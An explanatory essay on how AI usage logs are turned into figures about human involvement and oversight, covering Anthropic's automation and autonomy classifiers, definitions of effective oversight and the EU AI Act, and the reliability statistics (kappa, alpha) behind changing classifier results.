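# Measuring how much human oversight occurs in real AI use

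## How usage logs become figures about human involvement

In a report on how people and businesses use its Claude models, Anthropic (2026) classified about three quarters of the traffic on its API as automated. The API lets customers' programs call a model directly. A month later, the company's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined tool calls on the API, which are single actions by an AI agent, such as running code or sending a message. A human appeared to be in the loop for about three quarters of them.

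Both figures come from model-based classification, in which a language model assigns each stored record of AI use to a category and researchers count the results. The figures are compatible because they measure different things. "Automated" describes how a request divides work between a person and the model, while "in the loop" describes whether a person seems to play any part around a single action. Human involvement means any part a person plays in steering, approving or correcting what the AI does. It is a looser idea than human oversight, which requires someone who can understand what the AI does, judge it, and change or stop it. How much we can learn about oversight from either percentage depends on the steps between the log and the published number.

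### What a usage log holds

A usage log is a record of what a user or program sent to an AI model and what the model returned, along with details such as the account and the time. It does not record what happens afterwards. In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), the first study in Anthropic's Economic Index series, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues note that they cannot observe whether users check an answer against other sources, paste it into a document or treat it only as inspiration.

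The information in a usage log varies by product. In a chat product such as Claude.ai, the log keeps the conversation in order, so a reader can see whether the user replied with corrections.

A customer's program composes each request to a first-party API, and the answer may go straight into the customer's own software. API records can come from an insurer's program that sends ten thousand claim letters overnight for sorting, or from a lawyer chatting with Claude inside a legal software firm's app. The requests arrive with no metadata linking them to earlier exchanges, so Anthropic analyses each prompt-response pair alone, even when it comes from the middle of a longer session. The company calls this traffic "enterprise data" and its Claude.ai sample "consumer data" because each mostly represents that kind of use.

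A coding agent works in a loop of planning, acting, observing the result and adjusting, which is how Anthropic describes agents in general. Researchers can link requests from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, into whole sessions, including the moments when a user interrupts. Customers also build agents on Anthropic's API, but there Anthropic sees only individual tool calls and can't reliably reassemble them into sessions.

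### One conversation through the pipeline

Suppose a bakery owner asks Claude on Claude.ai to write an email to a flour supplier about late deliveries. Claude writes a draft. She replies that it is too polite and adds the dates of two missed deliveries. Claude rewrites it. She pastes the new version into her mail program and deletes the last paragraph before sending it.

A conversation enters the statistics only if it is sampled. For their analysis of automation, Handa and colleagues drew one million conversations from the free and Pro plans over one week in December 2024. The January 2026 report used a million Claude.ai conversations and a million API records from one week in November 2025. By mid-2026 Anthropic had replaced these weekly snapshots with a continuous sample of each day's conversations. The chat samples are drawn by conversation rather than by user, so someone who has thirty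 conversations in a week has thirty chances to be included. According to Anthropic, sampling by user instead has not changed the results much.

The sampled conversation then goes through Clio, a system that uses Claude to find patterns in millions of conversations without human reviewers reading them (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024). Clio first extracts attributes of the conversation, called "facets". A program can compute some facets directly, such as the number of turns, while a model produces others by answering a question about the transcript.

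Clio can use facets to group conversations without anyone choosing the categories beforehand. It converts a short summary of each conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. The k-means algorithm then groups nearby embeddings, and a model writes a title and description for each group and arranges the groups into a hierarchy. The baker's request might be placed in a group about business correspondence.

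The automation figures are simpler to produce because their facet has a fixed list of answers. Handa and colleagues published the prompt, which gives the model the transcript and one-line definitions of five "collaboration patterns". The model writes two or three sentences of reasoning and returns the name of one pattern. It should pick the most frequent pattern if several occur, and answer "None" if there is too little context. For the baker, who asked the model to refine her own draft, the expected label is "task iteration". The transcript doesn't include the deletion she made in the mail program, so the label can't reflect it.

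A program then adds up the labels. The automation share is

automation share = (directive records + feedback-loop records) / all records.

To break this share down by type of work, Handa and colleagues also had Claude match each conversation to one of nearly 20,000 task descriptions in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. The full list would not fit into a single prompt, so Claude started with 12 broad headings and worked down a tree of tasks.

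For the human-in-the-loop figure, Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls and had Claude judge each one in context, which included the system prompt (the customer's standing instructions to the model) and the conversation up to that call.

### Privacy thresholds and who can read the transcripts

Clio withholds small groups so that published results do not expose individuals. In the Economic Index, Anthropic reports a cell, such as one task in one country, only if it has at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts. For clusters of user requests, the minimums are 500 conversations and 250 accounts.

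Clio also prompts the model to leave private details out of conversation summaries and cluster descriptions, and another model deletes any cluster description that still contains them. Tamkin and colleagues tested this on 5,000 conversations with an automated auditor, which found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final cluster descriptions. They present this as empirical evidence, not a formal guarantee. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines the problem of extracting private information from Clio's output.

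The thresholds can also distort a breakdown. In a chart comparing tasks, Anthropic entered 0% for any collaboration mode that the privacy filter had hidden. For example, a task might have 16 directive records, 14 of task iteration and 14 of learning. Augmentation accounts for 28 of the 44, but both of its modes fall below 15 and are entered as zero, so the chart shows the task as mostly automated. Platform-wide totals are barely affected, since each common mode contains thousands of records, but figures for rare tasks might be distorted.

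Privacy rules also determine who can check the labels. For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off the size thresholds, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to accounts and read conversations flagged for violating its rules. Researchers who study work patterns have far less access. When Handa and colleagues checked 150 labels by hand, they used conversations on which users had submitted feedback, because the company's privacy policy allows staff to read those. They acknowledge that these conversations probably differ from ordinary use. For the API, Anthropic tested its newer classifiers on internal and synthetic data. Tamkin and colleagues came closer to ordinary traffic by reviewing 200 conversations by hand, including 100 random ones from Claude.ai, but they were checking Clio's summaries rather than the collaboration labels.

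### The five collaboration modes

The table gives the five modes with examples adapted from Handa and colleagues.

| Mode | Group | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | Hands over a complete task with little further interaction | Asks the model to reformat a technical document |
| Feedback loop | Automation | Reports back what happened when they tried the model's output | Pastes in an error from a Python script, then the next error |
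| Task iteration | Augmentation | Refines the model's output over several turns | Asks for a marketing strategy, then for concrete metrics in it |
| Learning | Augmentation | Seeks an explanation | Asks how neural networks work |
| Validation | Augmentation | Has the model check the person's own work | Submits a database query and asks whether its logic is right |

The two groups come from labour economics, where automation means technology that substitutes for human labour and augmentation means technology that complements it. On its public dashboard, Anthropic describes the difference as whether people prefer to delegate to Claude or collaborate with it. This goes a little beyond the data, because each label describes one conversation, and the person's preference may have had little to do with how that conversation went.

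Sorting conversations into automation and augmentation does not measure how active the person is. A programmer who pastes in twenty error messages over an afternoon counts towards automation, because the programmer is assumed to be mostly relaying information while the model does the task. A student who asks one question, reads the answer and leaves counts towards augmentation.

The border between the groups is also less firm than it looks in the table. In its mid-2026 edition, Anthropic illustrates the feedback loop with a user who asks for an edit to an email and then wants it more casual. Under the 2025 definitions, that is task iteration, because the user is refining the text and not reporting an outcome from elsewhere. The example may just be imprecise, with no change to the classifier. But if a classifier followed it, the baker's nearly identical conversation would move from augmentation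 to automation.

According to Anthropic, 3.9% of Claude.ai conversations in August 2025 and 3.0% in November fit none of the five modes. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) puts 77% of API use under automation and 12% under augmentation, which leaves a larger share, about 11%, in neither group. The API share may be larger partly because a single prompt-response pair often gives a classifier little information.

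The reported shares depend on whether unclassified conversations are counted in the total. Handa and colleagues reported 43% automation and 57% augmentation, which add up to 100%. Anthropic's January 2026 report gives 41% and 56% for the same first round of data. Dropping the unclassified conversations from the total would produce roughly that difference. The effect is small for chat, but with 11% of records unclassified, dropping them would raise an automation share of 77% to about 87%.

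### What OpenAI and Microsoft classify instead

Researchers at other companies have classified their logs differently. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Aaron Chatterji and colleagues classified individual messages from consumer ChatGPT accounts. They recorded each message's topic, whether it concerned work, and whether the user was "asking" for information or advice, "doing" (wanting the model to produce something) or "expressing" (neither of these). Both of the baker's messages would probably count as "doing". That category includes both tasks that a user hands over whole and tasks that they refine over ten turns, so OpenAI's share of "doing" can't be used in place of Anthropic's automation share.

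Microsoft's *Working with AI* (2025), by Kiran Tomlinson and colleagues, classifies each of 200,000 conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot twice by O\*NET work activity, once for what the user was trying to get done and once for what the AI did. The baker's goal might be dealing with a supplier, while the AI's action was writing. When the two match, the AI is performing the activity the user wanted done, and when they differ, it is helping with it. This is closer to the economists' distinction than OpenAI's categories are, but it doesn't show whether the user examined the result.

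Anthropic's mid-2026 edition keeps the automation share and adds a classifier that sorts what each conversation produces into more than 30 types, such as explanations, documents and apps. It also covers Claude Code and Cowork, a newer product that makes agents accessible to more people, because Anthropic found that chat transcripts no longer captured much of how people use its models.

### Content analysis and the model as coder

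Social scientists were turning texts into counts long before language models existed. Their method, content analysis, developed through the study of newspapers and propaganda in the first half of the twentieth century. A researcher chooses a unit of analysis, meaning what counts as one case, and writes a coding scheme that defines every category and sets rules for doubtful cases. Coders practise on a trial batch. Two or more then label the same material independently, and the researcher checks how well their labels agree before relying on the rest of the coding.

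In Klaus Krippendorff's standard textbook, *Content Analysis*, the aim is to make inferences that are both replicable and valid. Reliability is how consistently repeated coding of the same material gives the same result. Validity is how well a measure captures what it is said to measure, and it can be low even when coders agree perfectly.

Anthropic's pipeline has the same parts as a study with human coders. The prompt serves as the coding scheme, Claude is the coder, and "None" is the leftover category that any workable scheme needs. The pipeline costs far less than any team of human coders would. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running 100,000 conversations through Clio costs $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each.

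Counts depend on how the coder interprets the categories, so a model's labels need checking just as a person's do. A model does not tire and gets identical instructions every time, which removes some sources of error but not the main one, which is misinterpreting the categories. When a single model labels a million records, any misinterpretation also affects the entire sample. If the model labels program-generated text as a message from a person, collecting more records will not cancel out the error.

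Anthropic follows part of the traditional procedure, with a step much like pilot coding. For the measures it introduced in January 2026, its researchers drafted several versions of each classifier, compared the chat versions' ratings with a human researcher's on a small set of transcripts, and revised or dropped the weak ones. For some measures, including whether a task succeeded, a simple question matched human ratings better than an elaborate one. Anthropic set a modest standard, testing mainly for "directional accuracy", and warns against treating any of the measures as exact.

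Content analysts also separate manifest content, which a coder can point to in the text, from latent content, which the coder has to infer. A pasted error message is manifest. A coder can at best infer whether a person is behind an API request and would notice a bad answer in time to stop it, and many records contain no text to support that inference.

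## Automation, autonomy, involvement and oversight are different things

Anthropic gives "Translate this paragraph into French" as an example of a request that is high in automation and low in AI autonomy. The user hands over the whole task, so the conversation counts as directive, but the task leaves Claude few decisions to make. The transcript may not show whether anyone oversees the translation, because that depends on facts such as whether the user reads French.

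The example involves four separate properties:

- Automation is a way of dividing work between a person and a model, which Anthropic infers from the "directive" and "feedback loop" labels.
- AI autonomy is how much of the decision-making the user leaves to the model. Claude rates it from 1 to 5.
- Human involvement covers steering, approving and correcting. Watching also counts if the watcher is ready to step in, because letting an action go ahead is then a choice.
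- Human oversight is the narrower notion, because the person must also be able to understand and judge the work, and to change or stop it.

Oversight requires some involvement, but apart from that, each of the four properties can change while the other three stay the same. Suppose two people send the translation request, and each reads the answer before forwarding it to a customer. One is fluent in French, while the other can only check that the text looks complete. Automation, autonomy and involvement are the same in both cases, but only the fluent user can oversee the work. If that user then asks for a French advertisement and leaves the argument and tone to Claude, only autonomy rises, because the request is still directive and the user still reads the result once and can discard it.

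Automation can also change while the other three stay the same. A programmer asks a model for a script, and the script mishandles dates. If the programmer runs it and pastes in the error message, the conversation is a feedback loop and counts as automation. If the programmer finds the fault by reading the code and asks for a fix, the conversation is task iteration and counts as augmentation. In both cases, the programmer has corrected the model once and has the same control over it.

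Involvement can change on its own. For example, when an agent edits code for someone who understands none of it, that person can click "approve" at every step, or switch on auto-approve and leave the room. Clicking is a form of involvement, but the person provides no oversight in either case.

The published averages also show that more automation does not always mean more autonomy. In November 2025, less than half of Claude.ai use counted as automated, well below the API's share, yet Anthropic found that Claude.ai users gave the model more autonomy on average than API users did. A plausible reason is that businesses automate narrow jobs with fixed instructions, such as sorting emails into set categories, while people in a chat ask more open-ended questions.

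### What oversight requires

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) define effective oversight by its purpose, which they take to be mainly reducing risk. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold.

The person overseeing a system needs causal power, meaning the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. This might require a stop button on a factory robot, but staff using software that assesses university applications may only need to be able to disregard its recommendation. A mere observer lacks causal power, and so does someone with a stop button that doesn't work. The person also needs epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the situation, even if imperfect, to recognise a risk and know what to do about it.

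Self-control means being able to decide on an action and carry it out. Sterz and colleagues give the example of supervising a fleet of autonomous vehicles, which is so uneventful that a normal person's mind will wander. Finally, the person must have fitting intentions, which here means wanting to reduce the risk. A racist supervisor who overrides an admissions system whenever it ranks people of colour highly may have power, knowledge and self-control, but does not provide effective oversight.

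According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for the outcome. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, and how much of each condition is enough depends on the setting. They acknowledge that their account works better for judging whether oversight is effective than for deciding whether something counts as oversight. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts the four conditions and adds principles from work design, on the grounds that a motivating job makes fitting intentions more likely.

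People can be involved in a process without having any causal power over it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, gives the example of the exams regulator Ofqual, which used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. Lack of power may also affect how much people feel they know. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on responsibility in human oversight, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash than those who had one.

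EU law has its own list of requirements. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text of the AI Act's rule on human oversight, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this work must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor its operation
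- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must also confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it. Exceptions are possible for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

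Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the start date at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment. For AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as toys, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before the relevant date must comply only if their design changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

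Sterz and colleagues find most of their conditions in Article 14. The power to override or stop a system corresponds to causal power and self-control, and understanding the system and its output corresponds to epistemic access. Fitting intentions have little equivalent, because the law focuses on what people do. Sterz and colleagues also point out that the article does not mention understanding the system's input, which can matter just as much. The article requires providers to make it possible for people to be aware of automation bias, but *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

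Article 14 is about what people can do, while a usage log at best records what they did. The article also treats autonomy and oversight as separate, since it requires oversight measures to match a system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. A more autonomous system may therefore need more oversight, and a high autonomy score does not show that this oversight is missing.

### User roles, from operator to observer

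Researchers define autonomy in different ways. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines it as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. The paper describes five levels, each named after the user's role.

| Level | User's role | What the user does | Control the user has |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, calling on the agent for help | Full control of the workflow |
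| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the agent | Can edit the agent's work or take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent plans and acts | Can pause the agent and request changes, but may be unable to take over |
| 4 | Approver | Responds when the agent is stuck or needs a signature | Can approve or reject actions, and choose beforehand which ones need approval |
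| 5 | Observer | Follows the agent's activity logs | Can only switch the agent off |

To illustrate the levels, Feng and colleagues give the same research request to one agent at each level, keeping its model and tools fixed. At level 2, the user edits the agent's plan and does part of the analysis. At level 4, the agent displays its plan without asking for comments and later asks the user to confirm the report's format. The agent's capabilities are the same at every level, so they call autonomy a design decision.

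Anthropic's autonomy score also runs from 1 to 5, but it measures something else. A program that translates product descriptions all night with nobody present would score low because translation requires few decisions. It would rank high on Feng and colleagues' scale because it runs without user involvement. They give a similar example of an agent that has only a calculator but works continuously in the background.

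Anthropic's study of agents uses yet another meaning of autonomy, informally defined as the degree to which an agent operates independently of human direction and oversight. Claude rates each tool call on this scale from 1 to 10. A finding that more autonomous agents receive less oversight would therefore be partly true by definition.

The levels describe how an agent is built, not what happens when someone uses it. An approver may study each request or approve them all without checking, and Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the unsolved problems of level 4. An observer's off-switch resembles the stop button in Article 14, but it doesn't let the observer override a single decision while the rest continue. The user may also be an AI, since Feng and colleagues count any person or AI that makes the initial request as a user. An agent could therefore consult its "user"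 constantly without a person taking part.

### Hard cases

A coding agent asks permission before each command, and its user clicks "yes" forty times without reading. The user is heavily involved and has causal power, since clicking "no" would block the command, but lacks epistemic access because they don't know what they are approving. The EDPS considers a decision to be in effect automated when someone accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it. It borrows the term "quasi-automation" for decisions that people make under the influence of a system's recommendations. In a log, unread approvals look much like careful ones unless their timing shows that the user didn't read the commands.

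An expert who turns on auto-approve and watches the agent work leaves almost no trace of involvement until something goes wrong, but may still meet all four conditions for effective oversight. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code both auto-approve and interrupt more often, and it argues that effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters". This requires time as well as skill. If the agent can delete a database before the expert can react, the expert lacks causal power over that action. If the expert never interrupts, the log may be identical to that of a user who turned on auto-approve and stopped watching.

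Anthropic acknowledges that an agent may look autonomous at the API level but have human review downstream that the company can't observe. For example, an insurer's program might have Claude sort claims overnight, and an employee might review the results in the morning. The employee's review can count as oversight, because Sterz and colleagues include reversing faulty decisions. But if the program has already sent out rejection letters, the employee can no longer prevent those rejections and may only be able to reverse them. The EDPS regards the period before an output takes effect as the critical one for intervention.

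Some transcripts contain the words of a person who is not directing the model. For example, a forum might send every post to Claude to check for abuse. Each post appears where a user's instructions normally would, but its writer may not know that Claude is involved. In Anthropic's manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement in a tool call, but it sometimes saw involvement where there was none. The company therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds.

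The automation label understates the person's part in a feedback loop, since the interaction counts as automation even if the person keeps correcting the model. Whether the corrections amount to oversight depends on the person. An experienced programmer can read each fix and reject a bad one. A beginner who only copies error messages still learns whether the program runs, which is a limited form of epistemic access. But a security flaw may never produce an error message, so the beginner would have no reason to object.

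### From "automated" to "lacks oversight"

It is tempting to read an automation share of 75% as meaning that 75% of use lacks human oversight. Anthropic does not make this claim, but its language sometimes leans that way. When augmentation rose on Claude.ai in late 2025, Anthropic suggested that new features may have encouraged "more collaborative, human-in-the-loop interactions". The full inference needs four premises:

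1. The label is correct.
2. The record shows all relevant human activity.
3. Little back-and-forth means little control.
4. Involvement implies oversight.

The first three are needed to conclude that the automated records lack oversight. The fourth is needed because the 75% is a share of the total, so this reading implies that people oversee the other 25%.

A label can be wrong because the classifier misreads the record, but even a label that fits the record can misdescribe the work. For example, if an API record comes from the middle of a session, a request made after an hour of joint refinement can look like a complete task that someone handed over all at once.

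Human activity can fall outside the record before, during or after the exchange. At the insurer, an engineer may have tested the instructions on old claims and barred the program from rejecting any claim by itself. A supervisor may be watching a dashboard in the insurer's own software. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, suggests what better evidence would look like. It covers whether operators have explicit authority to override the system, how much work they receive per shift, how often they detect errors, and how they respond to anomalies that testers deliberately insert. An organisation could document all of this, but little of it would appear in a model developer's logs.

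Users can control a model with few messages, and more intervention is not always a sign of better oversight. Someone who specifies the content, format and wording of a notice in one message leaves little for the model to decide, and can still discard the result. Stopping the model once at the right moment may also matter more than sending twenty replies. A long exchange may mean that the user is failing to get what they want. The EDPS warns that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly has a deficient design and should not go into production.

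Involvement falls short of oversight when the person can't judge the output or doesn't try. A patient who asks Claude how two medicines interact is in the "learning" mode, which counts as augmentation, but may be unable to tell whether the answer is right. Having the final say is not enough either. The EDPS describes a tool that police in Durham, England, used to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers still decided between custody and rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool's recommendation.

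These failures don't all push the estimate in the same direction. Let *a* be the automation share, *p* the fraction of automated records that someone oversees, and *q* the fraction of all other records that someone oversees. Then

share without oversight = *a*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*).

Using the automation share, *a*, as the share of records without oversight assumes that people oversee none of the automated records (*p* = 0) and all of the others (*q* = 1). In an invented sample of 1,000 records, 750 are automated. People oversee 150 of those, so *p* is 0.2, and 100 of the other 250, so *q* is 0.4. That leaves 600 automated records and 150 others without oversight, or 750 in total. The number of automated records matches this total by coincidence, but the inference misclassifies 300 records. With other values of *p* and *q*, the total could be wrong too.

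### The case for a crude proxy

The automation share is still a practical rough proxy because researchers can easily produce it by applying the same prompt to a million records every few months. Gathering the evidence in the EDPS checklist would require observing people at work in each organisation, which nobody could do for all of a model's customers. The automation share can at least help researchers decide where to start gathering that evidence.

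The proxy may also track changes better than it measures levels. If *p* and *q* stay constant, a rise in the automation share changes the share of work without oversight by that rise multiplied by (*q* − *p*). In the invented sample, a ten-point rise in automation would mean a two-point rise in work without oversight, so the proxy would get the direction right but overstate the size. But if businesses check their automated output more carefully than people check answers in a chat, *p* could exceed *q*, and the proxy would move in the wrong direction. It would also mislead if *p* changed over time, for example because companies began to review more of their automated work.

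Anthropic similarly argues that its newer measures, including the autonomy score, are simple and can be informative together even if each is noisy. It cites two outside checks. Claude's estimates of how long tasks take correlate with the time people actually spend on software work, and its estimates of the education needed to understand a prompt correlate with workers' education across occupations. These checks support the general method, but neither tests whether a measure tracks oversight.

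A trend is only useful if the method of measurement stays the same. The directive share on Claude.ai rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August, then fell to 32% in November. Between the last two readings, Anthropic switched its classifier from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5. The company had previously found that the choice of model tends to have modest effects on the labels, but some of the seven-point fall may come from the switch.

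## Reliability: whether repeated classification gives the same answer

Anthropic switched classifiers in late 2025, which is like replacing a human coder partway through a study. Content analysts who have to do this ask the old and new coders to label some of the same material, so they can tell whether a change in the results comes from the texts or from the coder. Anthropic had made such a comparison one edition earlier, and it shows how much the automation share can depend on which model does the classifying.

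### Stability, reproducibility and accuracy

Krippendorff distinguishes three tests of a coding procedure, each more demanding than the last.

Stability is whether a coder who labels the same material again later gives the same labels. Checking it is useful for human coders, because people slowly change how they read a category. A language model set to minimal randomness gives nearly the same answer every time it receives the same prompt, so high stability is almost guaranteed. Repeated runs are more informative with some randomness switched on. If the model labels a conversation "directive" six times and "task iteration" four times, the conversation is probably a borderline case.

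Reproducibility is whether different coders reach the same labels when they work separately and follow the same written instructions. This is what most researchers mean by intercoder reliability. The coders have to work separately because reproducibility is partly a test of the instructions. Two coders who discuss every hard case will agree more often, but a third person who has only the coding scheme may not get the same results.

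Accuracy is whether the labels match a standard that researchers accept as correct.

A reliability test also has to measure agreement on the figure that researchers publish. If one coder chooses "learning" and another chooses "validation", the automation share is unaffected, because both modes count as augmentation. Confusing "feedback loop" with "task iteration" does change the share, because only the first counts as automation. The automation share could therefore be reliable even if classification into the five modes is mediocre, or the reverse.

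### Correcting agreement for chance

The simplest measure of reliability is the percentage of records on which two coders agree. But this percentage can be high even if neither coder reads the records. If each labels 90% of records "automated" at random, they will agree on about 82% of all records.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

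Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each coder uses each category. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the observed disagreement. *D*ₑ is the disagreement we would expect if we pooled all the labels and paired them at random.

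Suppose two coders each read the same 100 records and label each one automated or not automated. They disagree on 12 records, and each coder labels six of those 12 automated.

| | Mostly "yes" | Evenly balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "yes" | 85 | 44 |
| Both say "no" | 3 | 44 |
| Disagree | 12 | 12 |
| Observed agreement | 88% | 88% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 83.6% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.27 | 0.76 |
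| Alpha | 0.27 | 0.76 |

In the mostly "yes" sample, each coder says "yes" 91 times. Chance agreement is 0.91² + 0.09², or about 0.836, and kappa is (0.88 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836), or about 0.27. In the balanced sample, each coder says "yes" 50 times, so chance agreement is 0.5 and the same 88% agreement gives a kappa of 0.76.

Alpha and kappa are nearly equal here, but they differ more when one coder leans towards a category. Suppose the same coder says "yes" in all 12 disagreements in the mostly "yes" sample. Kappa rises slightly, to 0.30, because the coders' differing habits lower the agreement expected by chance, while alpha stays at 0.27. It is odd for a measure of agreement to improve when one coder consistently says "yes" more often than the other, and a new classifier might introduce this kind of consistent difference.

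Alpha also works with more than two coders, missing labels and rating scales. For Anthropic's 1-to-5 autonomy score, a version of alpha that squares the distance between ratings gives a disagreement between 1 and 5 sixteen times the weight of one between 4 and 5. Ordinary kappa would weight both equally.

### When one category dominates

Some statisticians regard the low kappa in the mostly "yes" sample as a flaw in the statistic, because the two coders gave the same answer on 88 of 100 records but scored barely above chance. Kilem Gwet proposed an alternative coefficient, AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. AC1 is 0.86 for the mostly "yes" sample and 0.76 for the balanced one, so it ranks the two samples in the opposite order from kappa.

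Defenders of kappa and alpha reply that a sample with hardly any variation can't show whether coders are able to tell the categories apart. The example partly supports them. The two coders agreed on only three of the 15 records that at least one of them marked "no", so they recognise the common case well but can't reliably find the exceptions.

The more useful coefficient depends on what the labels are for. A few disputed exceptions may matter little for an estimate of the overall automation share, especially if the errors cancel out. But someone studying human involvement in mostly automated traffic needs to find those exceptions. If coders agree on only three out of 15, they can't say much about what the exceptions have in common.

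Chance agreement is higher for API traffic than for chat because API records are more concentrated in one category. About three quarters of API records are automated, so two coders who agree on 88% of them and split their disagreements evenly would have a kappa of 0.68. On Claude.ai, where automation was 45% in November 2025, the same agreement rate would give a kappa of 0.76. Reporting a single agreement percentage for both products would hide this difference.

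Lopsided samples also make kappa less precise. By the usual large-sample approximation, the 95% confidence interval around 0.76 in the balanced example runs from about 0.63 to 0.89. In the lopsided example, the interval around 0.27 runs from about −0.12 to 0.66, so 100 records are too few to tell useless coding from fairly good coding. Getting an interval as narrow as the balanced sample's would take about nine times as many records. Researchers can instead include more of the rare records in the test, as long as they account for this when estimating how the coding performs overall.

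### The customary thresholds

Krippendorff recommends relying on data only when alpha is at least 0.800, and drawing only tentative conclusions when it is between 0.667 and 0.800. Many researchers also apply these cut-offs to kappa.

The thresholds for acceptable agreement are conventions. On Richard Landis and Gary Koch's widely used 1977 scale, a kappa of 0.65 counts as "substantial" agreement, as does anything from 0.61 to 0.80, but it falls short of Krippendorff's standard. Landis and Koch admitted that their divisions were arbitrary. Krippendorff ties the required level to the consequences of being wrong, which would be minor for a chart of how people use chatbots and much more serious for a decision that an AI system has enough supervision.

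Meeting a reliability threshold also doesn't show whether the errors favor one direction. Random errors tend to make differences between groups look smaller, while errors that consistently favor one direction change the total. Even with an alpha of 0.85, such errors could be large enough to create an apparent trend of several percentage points.

### Two Claude models read the same conversations

Anthropic used a different classifier in each of the first four rounds of its published Claude.ai series. It gives the shares in a summary of its January 2026 report and names the models in the individual reports.

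| Conversations from | Classifier | Automation | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to January 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 55% |
| February to March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42% | 55% |
| August 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 49% | 47% |
| August 2025, relabelled | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 45% | not given |
| November 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45% | 52% |

The relabelled row comes from a note in the September 2025 report. Because the change of model complicated the comparison with March, Appel and colleagues also ran the August data through the older classifier. Sonnet 4 labelled 49% of the data automated, and Sonnet 3.7 labelled 45%.

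The published series rises by seven points between March and August. When Sonnet 3.7 classifies both samples, the rise is three points, so the other four come from changing the classifier. Because all the figures are rounded, the rise with the same classifier could be anywhere from about two to four points.

Sampling error can't explain this gap because both models classified the same data. It would also be too small. With a million conversations, the 95% margin of error on a share near one half is about a tenth of a percentage point, though it should be somewhat wider because one person can contribute many conversations.

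Appel and colleagues correctly concluded that the direction of the trend held. Their other headline finding, that automation exceeded augmentation for the first time in August, is less certain. With Sonnet 3.7's figure of 45% for automation, that finding would hold only if the older model had left more than a tenth of conversations outside all five modes. If it left about as many outside as Sonnet 4 did (3.9%), augmentation was still ahead, at about 51%.

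We cannot tell from the two totals how often the models agreed on individual conversations. Out of every 1,000 conversations, Sonnet 4 classified 490 as automated and Sonnet 3.7 classified 450. The models could have disagreed on as few as 40, all classified as automated only by Sonnet 4, which would give a kappa of 0.92. The totals would be the same if Sonnet 4 alone classified 100 conversations as automated and Sonnet 3.7 alone classified another 60, but the models would then disagree on 160 and kappa would be 0.68. Anthropic has both sets of labels and could publish the full cross-tabulation without revealing anything about a particular user.

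The rerun also doesn't show which model was right. When Anthropic (2025) replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 3.7 Sonnet in March, it said the newer model was more accurate on its internal benchmarks. If Sonnet 4 was more accurate still, 49% is the better estimate for August, and the March figure may be too low. The gap between the models might not be four points in March, since they could disagree mainly about a kind of conversation that became common later. To settle this, Anthropic would have to run both models on both samples.

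The first comparison in the series has a similar problem. Between the January and March rounds, Anthropic also stopped filtering out conversations that were irrelevant to any occupation. It reported that the balance of automation and augmentation was essentially unchanged, while learning rose from about 23% to 28%. More people may have been asking for explanations, but the wider filter could also have let in more casual questions, and a new classifier might be more likely to label them as learning. Anthropic says the old and new filters lead to similar results.

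### The fall in November

Anthropic took the fall to 45% in November 2025 as a sign that the trend towards automation was slower than the August spike had suggested. In its note on the change of classifier, Anthropic calls the effects of such a change "modest" but gives no relabelled figure for November.

A four-point difference between classifiers is "modest" if the question is whether people automate about half of their conversations or nearly all of them. It matters more when the measured fall in automation, from August to November, is also four points. If Sonnet 4.5 produces an automation share four points lower than Sonnet 4 would, as Sonnet 3.7 did, then automation did not change over that period. If it produces a share two points higher, the real fall was six points.

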